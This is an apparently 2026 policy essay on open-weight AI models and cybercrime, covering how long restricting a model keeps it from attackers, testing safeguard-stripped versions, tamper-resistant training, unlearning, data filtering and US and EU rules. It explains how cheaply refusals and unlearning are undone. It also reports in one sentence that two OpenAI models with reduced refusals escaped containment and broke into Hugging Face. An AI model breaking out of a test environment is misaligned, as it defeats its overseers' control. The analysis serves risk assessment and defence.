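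The number of tasks can also mislead. A gain of five tasks that used to stop most attacks could matter more than a gain of 30 easier ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI and Z.ai, therefore recommends paying particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", those that most directly determine whether someone can cause a given harm.

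Using the best stripped model as the baseline assumes that criminals can and will use it. Many don't, judging by the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos collected, and the largest models need expensive hardware. A closed model that refused nothing could therefore add to crime just by being more convenient than an equally capable stripped one. A careful estimate of the added risk would include cost and ease of use as well as ability.

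Judging each release only against the last one can also hide a large cumulative increase. In the example, eight releases that each added five tasks would take the total from 60 to 100 without any one of them looking alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with the best stripped model from a fixed date as well as with the current one.

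### How much time a restriction buys

AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between closed models and the open-weight models that matched them at hacking. If a developer gives only verified defenders access to a new ability in January and the same gap holds, criminals will be able to download an open-weight model with that ability sometime between May and August. The restriction therefore gives defenders a head start of about four to seven months.

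Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build exploits, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about five months later. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. During those five months, according to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

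Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Defenders therefore need part of the gap to fix flaws and install the fixes.

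Suppose defenders need a month to get access and start work. The time they have to find flaws is then the gap before criminals get the same ability, minus that month and the time a fix takes to reach users.

| Gap between closed and open-weight models | Time to find flaws if fixes take three months | Time to find flaws if fixes take one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 4 months | None | 2 months |
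| 5 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10 months | 6 months | 8 months |

When fixes are slow, a four-month gap leaves no useful time and a seven-month gap leaves three months. Speeding up fixes by two months helps as much as lengthening the gap by two months, and it does not depend on what Chinese developers do. A delay like Z.ai's adds only two weeks.

#### What the calculation assumes

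The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind, which supports the lower end of AISI's range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for general capability. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump like that of Mythos Preview.

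The gap also varies with the task. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% at the time, according to The Decoder. Weeks later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 did worse on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, although no open-weight model had done better. Defenders may therefore have several months longer to prepare for some kinds of attack than for others.

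The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in November that Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 supports this, but its five-month lag is not very different from six months. More importantly, even a six-month lag was probably never enough to make most organisations safe.

Another assumption is that criminals can't use the restricted model in the meantime. Stolen accounts or leaked weights would end the head start early. If filters could reliably stop misuse of a model open to everyone, restricting it to verified users would add little time to the head start.

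Restriction might also lengthen the gap. The House committee says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, restricting access to a model would make it harder to copy. The calculation treats the gap as fixed, so it may underestimate the effect of a restriction.

Finally, the calculation applies only to abilities that open-weight models lack. Stripped models can already write a basic ransomware script, so preventing a closed model from writing one doesn't delay a criminal who is willing to switch models. Prevention may still stop a beginner who gives up after the first refusal.

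### Testing a deliberately altered version first

A developer that tests a model only with its refusals intact may not be testing the version criminals will use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before releasing weights matters more because the release can't be reversed. Tse and colleagues would make it a necessary step to test what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

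They divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with money and expertise comparable to the developer's. The least skilled group does not have to alter a model, because a more skilled person can remove its refusals once and share the result. A test should therefore assume a skilled attacker, even if few criminals are skilled.

To test a model thoroughly, a developer would remove its refusals, train a second version specifically for hacking, and give both versions good tools and many attempts. The developer would compare the results with those of the best existing safeguard-stripped model. It would also decide in advance which results would stop the release, because after spending heavily on training it would be tempted to explain away a bad result.

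OpenAI did most of this with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines did a narrower version with its Inkling models, which it fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The altered models gave no new uplift on hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It is unclear whether the existing models still had their refusals. If they did, the refusals probably lowered their results, which makes the comparison more reassuring about Inkling. However, Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to comply, not to hack better, so a specialist might get more out of the model.

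This kind of testing matters more as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens with size. A large model's refusals may therefore hide much more dangerous ability than a small model's.

Small developers can reasonably object to the cost of testing. The House committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing, but building realistic tests and paying experts to run them costs far more. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier, which seems sensible as long as someone has already tested a stronger model with its safeguards removed.

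The altered version is also dangerous, so a developer has to keep its weights secure and prevent it from acting outside the test. OpenAI failed to contain two of its models with reduced refusals, and they broke into Hugging Face.

A good test result may not remain valid, because programmers can later write better software for connecting the same weights to other tools, making the model more capable without changing it. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after important changes, including changes in how a model uses tools. A bad result at that stage can lead to new restrictions on a closed model, but for an open-weight model it can only serve as a warning.

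Tse and colleagues use such tests to sort models into three zones. Under their framework, a developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored versions that others may make. The developer should restrict or phase the release of a yellow-zone model, and should not release a red-zone model before reassessing it. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release, but give no results for a safeguard-stripped version. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework, so such results would have helped show whether the company applies its own standard.

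### Protections meant to survive alteration

Trained refusals are easy to remove, so researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards into the weights. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take almost as much work as training the model again. But according to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo these safeguards, and researchers' tests can make them look more durable than they are.

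Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but often it only hides it. Researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Developers could instead train selected abilities into separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

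A filter published with the weights won't stop a determined criminal, but it may prevent accidental misuse and discourage people with little skill. Developers can also mark the weights, which could help investigators who seize a criminal service's server identify the model it was running. The mark would not prevent the service from writing malware, and someone determined could probably remove it.

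Filtering dangerous material out of training data looks more promising. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning much better than models that developers patch afterwards, without performing worse on unrelated tasks. This evidence comes mostly from biology, where some dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings. Thinking Machines suggests models learn such findings from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning.

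#### Would filtering work for malware?

Writing malware depends much more on ordinary programming than on rare facts. A developer who removed every document that teaches the necessary skills from the training data would end up with a poor coding model that few people would want.

A filter could recognise documents that are more specific to attackers, such as the source code of real malware, criminal manuals, and detailed accounts of how attackers avoided particular security products. A model trained without them might make more mistakes in the parts of malware that least resemble ordinary software. This could hinder beginners, who don't know which information is missing or where to find it.

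Filtering the training data would do less to stop a competent criminal, who could supply the missing documents in the prompt. Tse and colleagues note that filtering does not prevent a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later. Using those documents would require reading unfamiliar code and adapting it, which a strong coding model does well. A criminal could also fine-tune the model on leaked malware.

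Filtering would affect defenders too. A model that has never seen malware may be worse at recognising it, and an analyst at a small company may be less able than a professional criminal to supply the missing material. Filtering might also miss what matters most, since a lack of security knowledge was not the main thing limiting gpt-oss.

A developer may achieve more by limiting a model's hacking practice than by limiting its knowledge. Thinking Machines complains that AI researchers often treat hacking tests as just another score to improve. A developer could leave hacking exercises out of the model's later training while keeping ordinary programming. The model would probably still learn some hacking, since general skill at debugging and planning carries over. An attacker with enough computing power could also add the exercises back.

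The best way to find out would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with malware-related documents and one without, and remove the refusals from both. Researchers would then test both models on attack and defence, with and without access to those documents. If the filtered model were worse at attack only without the documents, filtering would be a minor obstacle. If it were also much worse at defence, filtering would probably not be worthwhile. Until someone runs this experiment, filtering is a reasonable extra precaution against malware but a poor reason to publish the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

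### Arguments for and against open weights

Supporters of open-weight models argue that the models help defenders. A security team with its own copy of a model can use it during an attack even if commercial models refuse to help, as Hugging Face's staff did with GLM-5.2. The team can also adapt its copy. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

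The usual reply is that verified access to a closed model gives qualifying defenders a better tool without giving it to attackers. Defenders also have to act quickly to benefit from open weights, because they must patch every computer, while an attacker needs only one they missed.

Researchers have also learned much of what they know about safeguards from open weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study weights directly to discover how shallow trained refusals are. A developer could instead let approved researchers examine the weights of a closed model, but it might be slow to approve its critics. Researchers could also use older open-weight models to study how refusals work, but not to measure what the newest models can do.

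The economic argument for release is that freely available models lower prices and stop a few companies from controlling the technology. The House committee, which is hostile to Chinese models, acknowledges that American businesses use them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Critics rightly reply that a company using AI for customer service does not need a model that can build exploits, but programmers are important customers too, and skill at programming is hard to separate from skill at hacking.

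Independence from a few suppliers matters most when customers suddenly lose access, as Claude Fable 5 customers did in June 2026 under American export controls. The House committee argues that Chinese open-weight models only replace one dependence with another. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Still, a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, so the company depends on the supplier mainly for improvements.

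The strongest reason to restrict release is that nobody can recall published weights. Defenders of openness answer that recalling a model achieves nothing when an equally capable one is available elsewhere. That argument holds for a model that adds no marginal risk, such as Inkling if Thinking Machines is right about it, but not for the first open-weight model to acquire a dangerous ability, because no open equivalent exists yet.

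Restricting access to a model also lets its developer keep monitoring how people use it. AI companies' own reports show that monitoring misses a lot but has let them close attackers' accounts and help others find the same attackers. The gaps are a better reason to improve monitoring than to give it up.

It is less clear how much harm open weights have done. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time for criminals to plan attacks and for investigators to explain them, and an attack that used a privately run model might never be traceable to it.

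In a more worrying case described by the House committee, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used an open-source penetration testing tool from China with a DeepSeek model. This suggests that an open-weight model family can be useful in serious attacks even if it isn't the most capable available. It does not show that anyone had removed the model's safeguards, or that the attacker needed open weights, since a closed model might have done the same work.

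### Rules and proposals as of December 2026

American policy initially favoured openness. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Like later studies, it assessed how much open-weight models added to existing risks. That method still makes sense, but the report's conclusion is now mainly of historical interest because the best open-weight models of 2024 could not build the exploits that GLM-5.3 can.

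Congress has not yet settled on a replacement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

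Approval before release matters more for open weights than for closed models, because nobody can block access to open weights once they are published. Liability for unintended actions may be less relevant to malware, because a stripped model that writes ransomware on request does what its user intended. The original developer could also argue that somebody else removed the safeguards. An American law would have limited effect on weights that a Chinese company publishes in China.

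Another bill would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, made a similar case in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (20 November 2026). They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which became costly to remove once it was widespread. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models could take years. The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives.

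These recommendations address dependence on China much better than they address malware. Criminals don't bid for federal contracts, and they can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one. Equally capable alternatives could even add to the supply of models for criminals. The chairmen also recommend sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which would help regardless of where a model comes from.

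The EU's AI Act already regulates open-weight models. It exempts those under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are open. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a restriction does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

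Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uploads a stripped model probably falls below the threshold, even though the change may greatly increase the risk of misuse.

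This leaves much to the sites that host models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for malicious hacking but has applied the rule unevenly. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites as the natural place for identity checks once weights are public, but note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy. A site could require altered versions to keep the original's restrictions, which would give it a clear reason to remove those that don't, but it could not control copies on other sites.

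Anthropic has gone furthest in the other direction. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic can lift the pause when it chooses, and the pause gives it time to reduce successful attacks and mistaken refusals. However, the pause also delays access for ordinary customers and does not slow other developers. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a pause much longer than that would deny Anthropic's customers abilities that criminals could already download.
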